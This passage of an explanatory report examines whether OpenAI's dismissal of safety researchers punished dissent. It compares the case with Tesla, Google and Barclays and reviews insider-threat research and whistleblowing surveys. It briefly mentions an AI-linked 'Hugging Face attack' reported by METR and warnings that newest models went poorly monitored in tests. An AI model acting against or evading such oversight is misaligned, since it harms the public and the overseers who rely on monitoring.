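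Balesni has raised the possibility that the dismissals were not meant as punishment, writing that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If so, OpenAI did not retaliate, but its staff would have just as much reason to be careful about whom they talk to.

As in Aschenbrenner's case, the most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated comparable employees, in this case the others the investigators interviewed. They may have been chosen because they knew about Astra's design, knew Greenblatt, or had criticised the company. The question is whether any of them who had never criticised OpenAI had also sent outsiders disappearing messages and, if so, whether they kept their jobs.

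The investigators' report would also help if it has a reliable date. The wider breach could have been a reason for the dismissals if the investigators described it before 1 October, but it looks like an excuse if nobody at OpenAI mentioned it until the researchers published their letter. OpenAI could show all of this evidence to an independent lawyer without publishing any secrets.

### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

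Jacob Coxon faced none of these difficulties. He publicly resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in early September, warning that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. On 5 October he told the New York City Council that AI companies were "being extremely reckless given the stakes" (Digital Journal, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, 2026).

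Despite that headline, Coxon was a dissenter rather than a whistleblower in the stricter sense. He gave his own opinion and described what other researchers believed, but he does not seem to have released any documents. Anthropic therefore had no leak to trace, and it could not threaten his job because he had already given it up. His warning still had a large effect. Within days, the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the idea of pacing AI development.

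But Coxon was reacting to evidence that other people had made public. Days before he resigned, METR had published its report on the Hugging Face attack, which he described to the Journal as a moment of shock. METR could write that report only because OpenAI gave it access and employees such as Korbak worked with it. If the employees who understand the evidence are afraid to explain it to outsiders, a company could keep the public ignorant of what its models do, however many people resign as Coxon did.

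### Congress, the courts and new rules

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that they set out 11 groups of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI had treated it as a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

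The lawmakers also raised a New York Times report that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its 31 August answer to an earlier letter from Casar, and the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) called that answer insufficient two days later. If the Times is right, the two employees raised their concerns internally, as companies say they prefer, and this did not prevent the attack.

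Before the three had said anything in public, Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, who works on US policy at LawAI, a group that studies AI law, was more cautious. In a post quoted by Nolan, he wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report inside the company, but not those who go to private outsiders. He thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups, but added that this did not settle whether OpenAI was right to fire the three.

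OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer to the House letter. The House members who wrote it could not force the company to reply, but Democrats will gain subpoena power when they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*.

None of the three researchers appears to have brought a legal claim. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face attack and unsafe testing as grounds, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state's lawyers may still obtain internal records that could show what employees had warned about and how managers responded.

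OpenAI also does not appear to have published the rules on outside contacts that the three asked for. It did sign agreements that same week with four outside assessors, as it had promised in its October reply (listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). One of them, Apollo Research, has disclosed that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, according to an NPR report reposted as HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that the assessors can ask to speak to more people. But if Ruth worked there and was not on the approved list, she could not discuss the missing test results with Apollo until OpenAI had been involved.

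## Have other employers treated critics as saboteurs or data thieves?

The dismissals at OpenAI are hard to judge because the company holds most of the evidence. Some older disputes at Tesla, Google and the British bank Barclays are better documented. In the Tesla and Barclays cases, a judge or a regulator described how the employer's security staff searched for a critic and what the chief executive did with the results.

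### Tesla and Martin Tripp

Martin Tripp joined Tesla in October 2017 as a technician at the Gigafactory, its battery plant in Nevada, and signed several confidentiality agreements. He soon began to complain to his managers that his assembly line produced too much scrap, and he sent two emails about it to Elon Musk, the chief executive. Musk answered at least once that reducing scrap had to be "a hardcore goal", according to the federal district court in Nevada in *Tesla, Inc. v. Tripp* (2020). Tripp's managers also disciplined him at least three times for conflicts with co-workers, and on 17 May 2018 they moved him to another line.

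Ten days later Tripp emailed several reporters and asked to remain anonymous. He wrote that the plant produced far more scrap than Tesla admitted, that the company was further from making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week than Musk had said, and that Musk had sped up production in ways that caused safety problems such as smoking batteries. To support these claims, he had queried Tesla's production database, photographed the factory with his phone, and sent spreadsheets and an internal email to his private accounts. Linette Lopez of Business Insider used his material in two articles in early June.

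Musk ordered an investigation, and security staff used the database's logs to trace the figures in the articles to Tripp. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *When Elon Musk Tried to Destroy a Tesla Whistleblower*, he was the only person who had looked up the exact information that Business Insider published. The staff told him and a few others to hand in their laptops for a routine update, which was really a forensic search, and sent a plain-clothes guard to watch him on the assembly floor. When they interviewed him, he first denied being the source, then admitted it and said he had known he wasn't allowed to share the information.

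Tesla had investigated a real leak and found the right person. Then, late on 17 June, Musk emailed all staff to say that an employee, whom he did not name, had carried out "extensive and damaging sabotage". He wrote that this person had changed the production system's code and sent sensitive data to unknown third parties. He also speculated there might be more to it, and listed short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls), oil companies and rival carmakers among those who wanted Tesla to die.

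Tesla fired Tripp on 19 June and sued him the next day. Tesla's *Complaint* (2018) also alleged that he had put hacking software on three other people's computers, so that it would keep exporting data after he left and those people would be blamed. Judge Miranda Du's later summary of the undisputed facts includes Tripp's database queries but not the alleged hacking software.

On the afternoon of the lawsuit, someone claiming to be a friend of Tripp's phoned a Tesla call centre and warned that he was "extremely volatile" and heavily armed. Tesla had some reason for alarm, because Tripp had emailed Musk that morning to say that Musk had "what's coming to [him]". The company told the police, as any employer should. But Musk also told a Guardian reporter that Tripp was going to "come back and shoot people", and a Tesla spokesperson said he was coming to "shoot the place up". The employee who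 took the call had reported neither phrase.

Police found Tripp in Reno that evening, unarmed and crying. They decided he was not a threat and told Tesla so at 7:19 p.m. Over the next two days, Tesla's press staff sent the "shoot the place up" statement to more reporters. The local sheriff told Bloomberg Businessweek that after he had told Tesla the threat was false, the company asked him to issue a press release about it. He dropped his inquiry into the call when Tesla declined to make available a colleague of Tripp's who might have made it.

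Sean Gouthro, the factory's security manager, later made his own whistleblower report to the SEC. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, he alleged that Tesla's investigators had hacked into Tripp's phone, had him followed and misled the police about the surveillance. He said he saw a colleague reading the messages Tripp sent during breaks in his interview. Tesla called the allegations "untrue and sensationalized" and said Gouthro had raised no concerns until it fired him for poor performance, which he disputes. No court appears to have examined Gouthro's allegations, because Tripp's counterclaims concerned Tesla's statements about him, not its surveillance.

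Tripp's counterclaims were for defamation and for false light, a related claim about misleading publicity. Du rejected both in September 2020. She held that he had voluntarily entered a public controversy, so he had to show that Tesla knew its statements were false or did not care whether they were, and he could not. She also held that none of the statements was false in substance, because "sabotage" was at most an exaggeration, his custom queries were close enough to code changes, and Tesla had received a report about him. This seems generous to Tesla, but Du had to decide only whether the gist of each statement was true, not whether the company had treated him decently.

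Tesla's largest claim, for about $167 million in lost share value, failed in the same ruling. The share price had fallen by only 20 cents after one article and 78 cents after the other, and had recovered by the next trading day. But Du let the company pursue punitive damages and $261,919 in investigation costs.

The two sides settled that November. According to Chiem (2020), in *Ex-Worker To Pay $400K To End Tesla 'Saboteur' Feud*, Tripp agreed to pay Tesla $400,000 and never to discuss his employment there, and acknowledged that a short-seller of Tesla's stock had funded his counterclaims. Burnson (2020), in *Ex-Tesla employee who tussled with Elon Musk must pay up*, wrote that Tripp "admitted" violating trade-secret laws, but by Chiem's account of the court filing, he only agreed not to contest that he had violated them.

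Nobody ruled on whether Tripp's claims about the factory were true. Tesla conceded that scrap rates had been high early in Model 3 production but called this normal, and it denied his claim that punctured battery cells had gone into customers' cars. Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week that July, which weakens his warning about the production target. Fortune (2018) reported that Tripp also filed a complaint with the SEC. SEC staff interviewed him, but no result appears to be public.

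### Google and Margaret Mitchell

Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Gebru had led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, who started the team and co-wrote the paper. Mitchell publicly criticised Google over Gebru's departure and reportedly ran an automated search of her own work files for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru.

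Google locked Mitchell out of its systems and spent weeks investigating her for moving thousands of files outside the company, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Second Google AI Ethics Leader Fired, She Says Amid Staff Protest*. It fired her on 19 February 2021. Google said in a statement that it had confirmed multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration" of confidential business documents and other employees' private data (Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). It said investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplining her (The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*).

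Mitchell replied that she did not know about the allegations, according to KTVZ's *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team*. She had already posted on Twitter a long memo criticising Google, which she had written on the day it shut off her email.

The same files could fit both Google's accusation and an innocent explanation. A manager who searches her own mailbox for signs of discrimination will find colleagues' messages, personnel matters and probably some product plans. If she copies the results, she takes other people's private data, whatever her intent. Google owes those colleagues some protection, and they may never have agreed to have their messages used as evidence in someone else's dispute. A collection of thousands of files could also easily include documents that had nothing to do with Gebru.

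Knowing which files Mitchell sent, and where, would help show which explanation is right. Google does not appear to have published either detail, and no court or regulator appears to have examined the dismissal.

### Google's dismissals of worker organisers

Google had given a similar reason when it fired four employees in November 2019. Its security and investigations team told staff that the four had committed "clear and repeated violations of our data security policies", Vice reported. Staff activists had been protesting against Google's work with US Customs and Border Protection and its hiring of IRI Consultants, a firm known for helping employers resist unions. One of the four was Laurence Berland, a software engineer. According to KQED's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize*, Google said the violations included viewing and sharing information from colleagues'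 calendars and work materials.

Soon afterwards Google fired a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers. She had created a pop-up message reminding colleagues of their right to organise, and Google said she had abused her access to internal tools.

US law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces this law, issued a complaint alleging that Google had illegally spied on organisers and then fired Berland and Spiers (Fortune (2020)). A complaint is an accusation that an administrative judge must then rule on.

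The board alleged that several of Google's rules against viewing internal documents were themselves unlawful and that the company enforced them selectively, according to a New York Times report quoted by Common Dreams (2020). If so, Berland could have broken a security rule, as Google said, and still have had a strong case. Google had fired several other employees after the protests, but the board at first challenged only the dismissals of Berland and Spiers, as Elinfonet reported. It later widened its case.

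Berland settled privately in July 2021, and Google denied wrongdoing (Fortune, 2021). The trial on the other allegations began that August and stopped after the judge ordered Google to release 1,507 documents about its work with a union-avoidance consultant. Google had withheld the documents as privileged legal communications. Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* reported that the legal battle had revealed "Project Vivian", a secret campaign against union organising that Google ran from 2018 to 2020.

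In March 2022 Google settled with six engineers on undisclosed terms, and a spokeswoman said the company stood by its security policies (Style Magazine's *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing*). Because of the settlement, no judge decided whether the dismissals were lawful. Project Vivian makes it harder to believe that Google was indifferent to Berland's organising, though it does not prove that investigators looked into him because of it.

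### Barclays and the anonymous letter

In June 2016 a Barclays board member received a letter signed "John Q. Public" from someone who claimed to represent a shareholder. The letter raised concerns about a man the bank had hired, and about how Jes Staley, its chief executive, had dealt with those concerns at a previous employer. A second anonymous letter, apparently from a group of Barclays employees, arrived three days later with similar allegations.

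Staley thought the first letter was malicious and came from an outsider. The bank's whistleblowing policy covered only employees at the time, so he believed it did not apply. On 28 June he asked the bank's security department to identify the author. The next day the heads of compliance, legal and human resources advised him not to. He accepted the advice, and the bank's whistleblowing team told the security department not to trace the author. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's two main financial regulators, set out its findings on what he did next in its *Final Notice* (2018).

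On 8 July compliance staff told Staley in a call that the allegations about the bank's hiring process appeared to be unsubstantiated, and that they would not try to identify the author in these circumstances. He wrongly took the call to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing, and three days later he told the security department that he had clearance to continue. The department sent the envelope to a Barclays employee in the United States, whose contacts found out when and where the author had bought the postage and how much it had cost. Security staff tried and failed to get video footage of the purchase, and by early August they had given up trying to identify the author.

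The board learned of the search in early 2017 and reported it to the regulators. In May 2018 the FCA fined Staley £321,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined him another £321,230, according to its *Final Notice* (2018). Together the fines came to about 14% of the annual income the FCA used to calculate its fine.

The regulators found that Staley had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but they did not find that he lacked integrity. He kept his job, which some commentators criticised (MinterEllison's *First case brought by the FCA and PRA under the SM&CR*). The Bank of England announced that Barclays also had to tell the regulators each year, until the end of 2020, about any attempt it had made to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The FCA later banned Staley from senior posts in finance over a different letter.

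Barclays' own investigation found nothing to support the allegations in the two letters, but the regulators still penalised Staley, reasoning that he was a subject of the complaint and should have kept his distance from it. The FCA's objection did not depend on whether the critic was right or was an employee. It also did not mean that a bank may never look for an anonymous author. Barclays' policy allowed this if its whistleblowing team had found the allegations both false and malicious, but Staley could not make that decision himself because the allegations were about him.

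### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Did data leave the company? | Who ordered the inquiry? | Was the rule enforced evenly? | Did anyone independent rule on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripp | Yes, as he admitted | Musk, whose production claims the leak challenged | No public comparison | A judge, on some claims from each side; the rest settled |
| Mitchell | Google says so | Not public | No public comparison | No |
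| Google's organisers | Unclear; Google said that Berland viewed and shared colleagues' information | Not public | The labour board alleged that it was not | No, the case settled during the trial |
| Barclays | Staley emailed the letter to a friend outside the bank; there is no sign that its author took any files | Staley, a subject of the letter | No, he departed from the bank's normal practice | Yes, two regulators |

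A data leak gave a company something to investigate, but it doesn't explain everything the company did afterwards. Tesla had every right to look for Tripp, but it did not need to keep telling reporters about a shooting threat that the police had dismissed. Du wrote that, even with every inference drawn in his favour, this was "an attempt to undermine Tripp's credibility". In the same order, she noted that Tripp had admitted sharing information without permission.

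Employees can have mixed motives too. Tesla said that Tripp leaked because he was angry about being moved to another line, and he did write to reporters soon after the move. But he had been complaining about scrap since shortly after he arrived.

The easiest safeguard to arrange in advance is to keep the person under criticism from ordering the inquiry. Staley seems to have sincerely believed that the letter was a malicious attack on a colleague, but the FCA concluded that his own interest in the complaint had overridden his objectivity. Musk chose to have Tesla look for the leaker, then received the results and announced them to all staff before the company had finished investigating. At Google, a review committee recommended disciplining Mitchell. That seems better, but the committee's value as a safeguard depends on who chose its members and what they saw. It is also not public who decided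 to search the records of the researchers OpenAI dismissed.

Consistent enforcement is harder to check from outside, as it is at OpenAI. The labour board could at least ask Google about employees who had broken the same rules and kept their jobs. Tripp's case may have no useful comparison, because few workers send production data to a reporter, and a company that fires everyone who does so is treating them equally.

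Settlements kept much of the evidence from the public. Tripp may no longer discuss his job, and the terms of the Google engineers' settlement are secret. Staley also settled, but the regulators still published a detailed account of his conduct. Their decision was also easier than a court's would be in a case like Tripp's, because they had no misconduct by the letter's author to weigh against Staley's. When a critic has broken a rule and the employer also wants her gone, the outcome can depend on how much the law requires her to prove about the employer's motive.

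## Do the warning signs of an insider threat also pick out dissenters?

Tesla went looking for Martin Tripp because his figures had already appeared in the press. Insider-threat programs also try to identify dangerous employees before anything goes wrong. They rely on indicators such as disgruntlement, where an employee resents her employer or feels wronged by it. Security staff have good reason to worry about this, since people who sabotage an organisation usually have a grudge against it. But employees who openly criticise their employer often resent it too, and their criticism makes them easier to notice.

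### Sabotage and grievances

Some of the evidence comes from *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security group at Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which current or former staff or contractors set out to sabotage an American organisation or harm a particular person. The researchers found the cases through news reports, court databases and Secret Service fraud investigations. For each case, they used investigators' files, court records and interviews to answer several hundred questions, working backwards from the damage to the moment when the insider first thought of causing it.

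Of the insiders studied, 85% had held a grievance beforehand, nearly always about work. In 92% of the cases, a particular event or series of events had prompted the insider to act, most often a dismissal (47%), a dispute with an employer (20%) or a demotion or transfer (13%). Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84%. In one case, a company told the graphic artist who had built its website that it planned to suspend him for absenteeism. He logged in later that day and deleted parts of the site.

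Other people saw 57% of the insiders as disgruntled, and 80% had already drawn attention through behavior such as arriving late, arguing with colleagues or doing poor work. A company that ignored an angry system administrator would be taking a real risk.

The findings apply less well to the theft of model weights and algorithmic secrets. Keeney and colleagues left out cases in which the insider mainly wanted money or information, and such a thief may have no grievance against his employer. Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding was promoting a start-up while he took Google's files, and a search for resentful engineers might well have missed him.

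### The critical-path model

Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, combined findings like these into a model, which the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published in 2015. They describe a path with four elements:

1. Personal predispositions, such as a psychiatric disorder, trouble getting along with people, a history of breaking rules, or contacts with hostile groups.
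2. Stressors, such as a death in the family, debt or a bad performance review.
3. Concerning behaviours that colleagues can see, such as security violations, arguments or unreported foreign travel.
4. Problematic responses by the organisation, which may ignore the warning signs or handle the employee so roughly that she becomes more dangerous.

On this model, risk rises as the factors accumulate, roughly in that order. Very few employees show all of them, and sensible management can stop a person from progressing further. The fourth factor makes the employer partly responsible. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' communications and hacked the company several years later. He said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him.

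They warn that dismissal can provoke an attack, but they seem to overstate the evidence. They write that dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure systems. Their footnotes are unclear, but if they mean the 2005 study, the figure is far too high. In that study 59% of the insiders had already left their jobs, and employers had fired about half of those, so dismissed employees made up a little over a quarter of all the insiders.

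The third element can easily include dissent. Shaw and Sellers apply their model to Benedict Arnold, the American general who defected to the British in 1780, and list a "petulant letter to Congress" among his concerning behaviours. They also mention that Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who spied for Israel, had threatened to sue his supervisor. These complaints look like warnings in hindsight because both men betrayed their country, but plenty of loyal employees write to legislators about how their employer has treated them. Writing to a member of Congress was one of the lawful choices open to Ruth.

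One dispute can also produce more than one warning sign. Suppose Ruth complains about the missing test results and her manager punishes her with a bad review. The review counts as a stressor, and if she then loses her temper in a meeting, that counts as a concerning behaviour. She now looks more dangerous than before she complained, partly because her manager punished her. Aschenbrenner says the warning OpenAI gave him over his memo to the board later counted against him in much the same way.

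### What studies of offenders leave out

Keeney and colleagues studied people who had committed sabotage and counted how many had been aggrieved. A security team needs to know how many aggrieved employees go on to commit sabotage, which the study could not measure because it did not include aggrieved employees who did no harm. It also had no comparison group of ordinary colleagues. If 85% of those colleagues were aggrieved too, a grievance would be useless as an indicator. That seems unlikely, but nobody can tell from these 49 cases how useful an indicator it is.

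Keeney and colleagues acknowledged that organisations often keep insider incidents quiet, so the known cases may not resemble the rest. Hindsight also makes a man's old complaints look ominous once researchers know he deleted his employer's billing system, but nobody collects the same complaints from colleagues who did no harm. Shaw and Sellers concede that the science of judging security risks "remains in its infancy" and that its ability to predict who will do harm is not well established.

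The rarity of malicious insiders makes this worse. In an invented example, a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 5 are malicious and 200 are open dissenters. None of the dissenters is malicious. The company flags anyone who seems to have a grievance, with these results:

| Group | Employees | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 5 | 4 |
| Open dissenters | 200 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 4,795 | about 400 |
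| Total | 5,000 | about 504 |

The flag catches four of the five malicious employees, but fewer than 1% of the people it picks out are malicious. It also puts 100 dissenters under suspicion, and a dissenter is about six times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary harmless colleague. The assumed number of dissenters is not unreasonably high, since more OpenAI employees than that reportedly signed the petition for slower AI development.

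Someone the flag picks out is about eight times as likely to be malicious as the average employee, so a security team could reasonably use it to decide whose access to review first. But it would be a very poor reason to read someone's private messages. Even a better flag, one that caught all five malicious employees and wrongly picked out only 1% of the others, would be wrong about ten of every eleven people it picked out.

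Security teams can narrow the list by combining indicators. Suppose the company looks only at flagged employees who have also made an unusual download, leaving 3 of the 4 malicious employees and 10 of the other 500. Almost a quarter of the remaining suspects are then malicious. But a whistleblower who has downloaded files as evidence also meets both criteria, so the second check may clear most of the other aggrieved employees and leave her on the list.

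### From Executive Order 13587 to the 2024 guidance

In October 2011, after the soldier Chelsea Manning had given hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks, President Barack Obama signed *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011), which required every agency that used classified computer networks to set up an insider-threat program. Section 7(e) bars these programs from trying to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that are lawful and protected under whistleblower statutes or similar rules.

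This exclusion is clear, but it covers only protected disclosures, so it does not obviously help an employee who criticises her agency without disclosing anything. The order also gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so if a program pursued a lawful whistleblower anyway, she would need some other law to stop it.

The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) required agencies to gather threat-related information for central analysis, monitor employees' use of classified networks, train staff to be aware of insider threats, and protect civil liberties. The policy covered espionage, violence and the unauthorised disclosure of classified information. The Federation of American Scientists, which ran a project on government secrecy, objected in *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* to treating these as a single category, because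 doing so allowed agencies to use spy-hunters and counterterrorism specialists against suspected leakers.

In June 2013 Jonathan Landay and Marisa Taylor of McClatchy reported on how US agencies were guarding against insider threats (reprinted by Truthout as *Obama's Crackdown Views Leaks as Aiding Enemies of US*, 2013). Millions of federal employees and contractors had to watch their colleagues for "high-risk persons or behaviors", and could face penalties, including criminal charges, if they failed to report them. The Department of Education told staff that stress, divorce, money problems or "frustrations with co-workers or the organization" might turn a trusted colleague into a threat. A 2012 Defense Department strategy described leaking as "tantamount to aiding the enemies of the United States". The Department of Agriculture's online tutorial, "Treason 101", taught employees to recognise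 the psychological profile of a spy.

As McClatchy described them, none of these documents named lawful whistleblowers as a threat. They grouped spies with leakers, and an employee who gives classified files to a newspaper has usually broken the law. But an employee told to report colleagues who seem frustrated with the organisation can't know whether a colleague is planning to leak files or to write to an inspector general. A Pentagon official who disliked the program told McClatchy that whistleblower laws forbid retaliation but do not stop managers from profiling people beforehand.

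Ilana Greenstein, a former CIA case officer, said something like this had happened to her. After she used the agency's internal process to allege mismanagement in its Baghdad operations, security officials began to scrutinise her. When she mentioned in a polygraph test that she was writing a book, the CIA demanded her personal computers. She said she had been "instantly turned into a security threat" for wanting to improve the place. The CIA declined to comment, so this account gives only her side. Her experience came before the 2011 order, although McClatchy reported that the order extended practices intelligence agencies had followed for years.

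Schneier (2013), in *Obama's Continuing War Against Leakers*, thought that combining behavioural profiling with reports from colleagues was unlikely to work. He quoted a news report saying that experts did not consider the techniques scientifically proven.

Official guidance has since become more careful about whistleblowers. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) advises agencies to include whistleblower protection officials in the group that designs a program. It also recommends training analysts about unconscious bias and using only data with a rational connection to insider threats. Agencies must train both program staff and the general workforce in whistleblower protection, according to a task force fact sheet.

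The guide also tells employees that programs monitor anomalous behaviour and "do not target individuals". This is a bit too reassuring, since an analyst eventually has to identify the person behind the behaviour. Involving whistleblower officials is a more useful safeguard, provided they can see and object to individual cases as well as comment on the program's design.

### Help for employees under stress

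Defenders of these programs say that an indicator should lead to support and never count as proof of guilt. A senior Pentagon official told McClatchy that if lawyers, security officials and psychologists notice that someone has money trouble or is working badly, her superiors can try to relieve the stress before she becomes a threat. This is a good answer to the problem of false alarms, because if a flag leads only to an offer of help, 500 mistaken flags do little damage and may even do some good.

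Counselling is a less satisfying answer for dissenters. A counsellor may be able to help with private problems such as debt and divorce. But if an engineer is angry because her company hid a bad test result, offering her counselling treats her complaint as a symptom of a personal problem, when somebody needs to find out whether she is right about the test.

Official advice doesn't show whether programs actually respond with support. Of the insiders in Keeney and colleagues' study whose behaviour had worried people beforehand, 74% had faced some consequence for it and attacked anyway. But the study included only saboteurs, so it can't show how often early intervention works. An employee who calmed down after a kind word from her manager would not appear in it. To test the defenders' claim, agencies would have to count how many flagged employees received help, how many lost their access or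 their jobs, and how many had previously complained about the agency.

Some precautions don't require anyone to judge an employee's mood. In 26% of the sabotage cases, the attacker had left the company and used access that the employer had not disabled. Closing accounts as soon as people leave would have prevented this, and it would have treated loyal, angry and dissenting employees alike.

### Automated risk scores

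Shaw and Sellers suggested that analysts could score each risk factor, add up the scores and compare the total with known cases. Software can do the same for a whole workforce. By 2021 the US Army was using machine learning to look for worrying patterns in its personnel's behaviour. Shaw wrote in a later article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, that the critical-path model has often featured in work on detecting insider risk.

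A score based on past offenders has the same problems as the studies. It can only reflect people who got caught, so it may miss a careful thief who gives few signs. If the software also scans staff messages for hostility, it will have far more material on people who argue in writing. Tomek Korbak's public criticism of OpenAI would presumably raise such a score, though there is no public sign that the company scored him this way.

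A risk score can also obscure why an employee came under suspicion. A manager who tells an investigator to look into a critic has to give a reason, which somebody may later question. If he cites a high score instead, even he may not know that most of it came from the employee's criticism.

However, automation could make enforcement fairer. The invented firm reviewed only the people who had signed a critical letter, but software that checked every employee would also have found the 196 others who had broken the same rule. Before relying on a scoring tool, a company could also test whether it flags people who signed such letters more often than it flags colleagues in the same jobs who didn't.

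## How much do monitoring and fear of retaliation silence employees?

Insider-threat programs can put critics under suspicion, but they may do more harm by making other employees cautious. Three questions help gauge that effect: how often do people who see wrongdoing report it, how often do they suffer for reporting it, and does monitoring alone make employees say less? Researchers have surveyed employees about reporting and retaliation for more than forty years, but they have much less evidence about monitoring, and almost none of that evidence comes from AI companies.

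### Reporting rates

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey U.S. Trends Report* (2025) gives the latest American figures, which cover staff at for-profit companies. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) reports older but much larger surveys of federal employees. The board is an independent agency that hears these employees' appeals and studies how the government treats them.

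| Survey | Respondents | Saw wrongdoing | Of those, told someone | Perceived retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2023 | More than 2,800 | 46% | 64% | 49% of those who reported |
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | About 42,000 | 11% | 65% | 36% of reporters whose identity became known |
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 1992 | 13,432 | 18% | 60% | 37% of reporters whose identity became known |

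The reporting rates are similar, but the board's 65% includes people who told only a relative or a co-worker. Just a third of those who saw wrongdoing in 2010 told their immediate supervisor, 5% told their agency's inspector general (an internal watchdog), and 0.6% told the news media.

The wrongdoing in the board's survey was also mostly waste. Asked for the most serious wrongdoing they had seen, 39% of observers named a badly managed program, and fewer than 5% named a danger to public health or safety. People may well report dangers more readily than waste. In the same survey, 97% of employees said a threat to people's lives would be important to their decision to report, though what people say in a survey may not match what they would do.

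According to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, reporting fell from 75% in 2017 to 71% in 2020 and 64% in 2023. The 2017 figure is uncertain, because in 2018 the group announced a rate of 69% and called it a record (Corporate Compliance Insights, *Global Workplace Survey*, 2018). If 69% is the better figure, reporting rose slightly by 2020 before it fell.

### What happens to people who report

These retaliation rates measure what employees believed. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) defines its measure as retaliation "perceived by employees after they reported misconduct". Some of those employees will have received a bad review because their work was poor. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board adds that employees may count things as retaliation that the law doesn't. Of the roughly 400 people in its 2010 survey who described a reprisal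 or a threat of one, 64% said that colleagues or managers had shunned them, which is not illegal. About half said they had received a poor performance appraisal.

The surveys can also miss the people who suffered most. In the board's survey, 9% of those 400 people said their agency had fired them. This puzzled the board because it surveyed only current employees, so anyone fired would have needed to return to a government job to be included.

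On these figures, retaliation is common but not the usual result. Among federal employees whose identity became known, 44% said in 2010 that nothing had happened to them, and 7% said management had given them credit. In 1980 the shares were 55% and about 11%, according to the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984).

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) gives a much lower figure. In 2021, 6.5% of federal employees said they had experienced or observed retaliation for whistleblowing, down from 14.3% in 2016. But this is a share of all employees, most of whom had not reported any wrongdoing, so it doesn't measure how risky reporting is.

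A company that logs everything could more than double the risk of retaliation for reporting wrongdoing by exposing who made each report, even if its managers became no more vindictive. In 2010, only 43% of the federal employees who reported wrongdoing said that others had identified them as the source, and 36% of those identified suffered a reprisal or a threat. If the rest escaped retaliation, that was about 15% of all reporters. If better logs had exposed everyone who reported, and managers had treated them all the same way, the share would have risen to 36%. This estimate is rough because the people who stayed hidden may have raised milder complaints.

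The board also asked inspectors general how they would advise someone they cared about deeply who asked privately whether to report something to an office like theirs. Many said they would encourage reporting, but most added a warning about the consequences, especially retaliation.

### Fear, futility and guesswork

Fear of punishment may keep fewer people quiet than doubts about proof or a belief that nothing would be done. In 2010 the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board asked all its survey respondents what would affect their decision to report wrongdoing if they saw it tomorrow. The most common worry, at 74%, was whether they had enough proof. A belief that nothing would be done would influence 54%, and fear that their agency would suspend, demote or fire them would influence 37%.

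This finding may reassure companies, which can fix futility by acting on reports, but the question was hypothetical and most of the people answering it had seen no wrongdoing that year. Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture* reports that more than 85% of employees in its data would report misconduct, but fewer than half of those who see it do, mainly because they fear retaliation. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) found that a third of American workers fear negative consequences if they report misconduct. Both firms have a commercial interest in the problem, since Ethisphere works in ethics and compliance and Outten & Golden practices employment law. Even so, people who have actually faced the choice may give more weight to fear than people who are imagining it.

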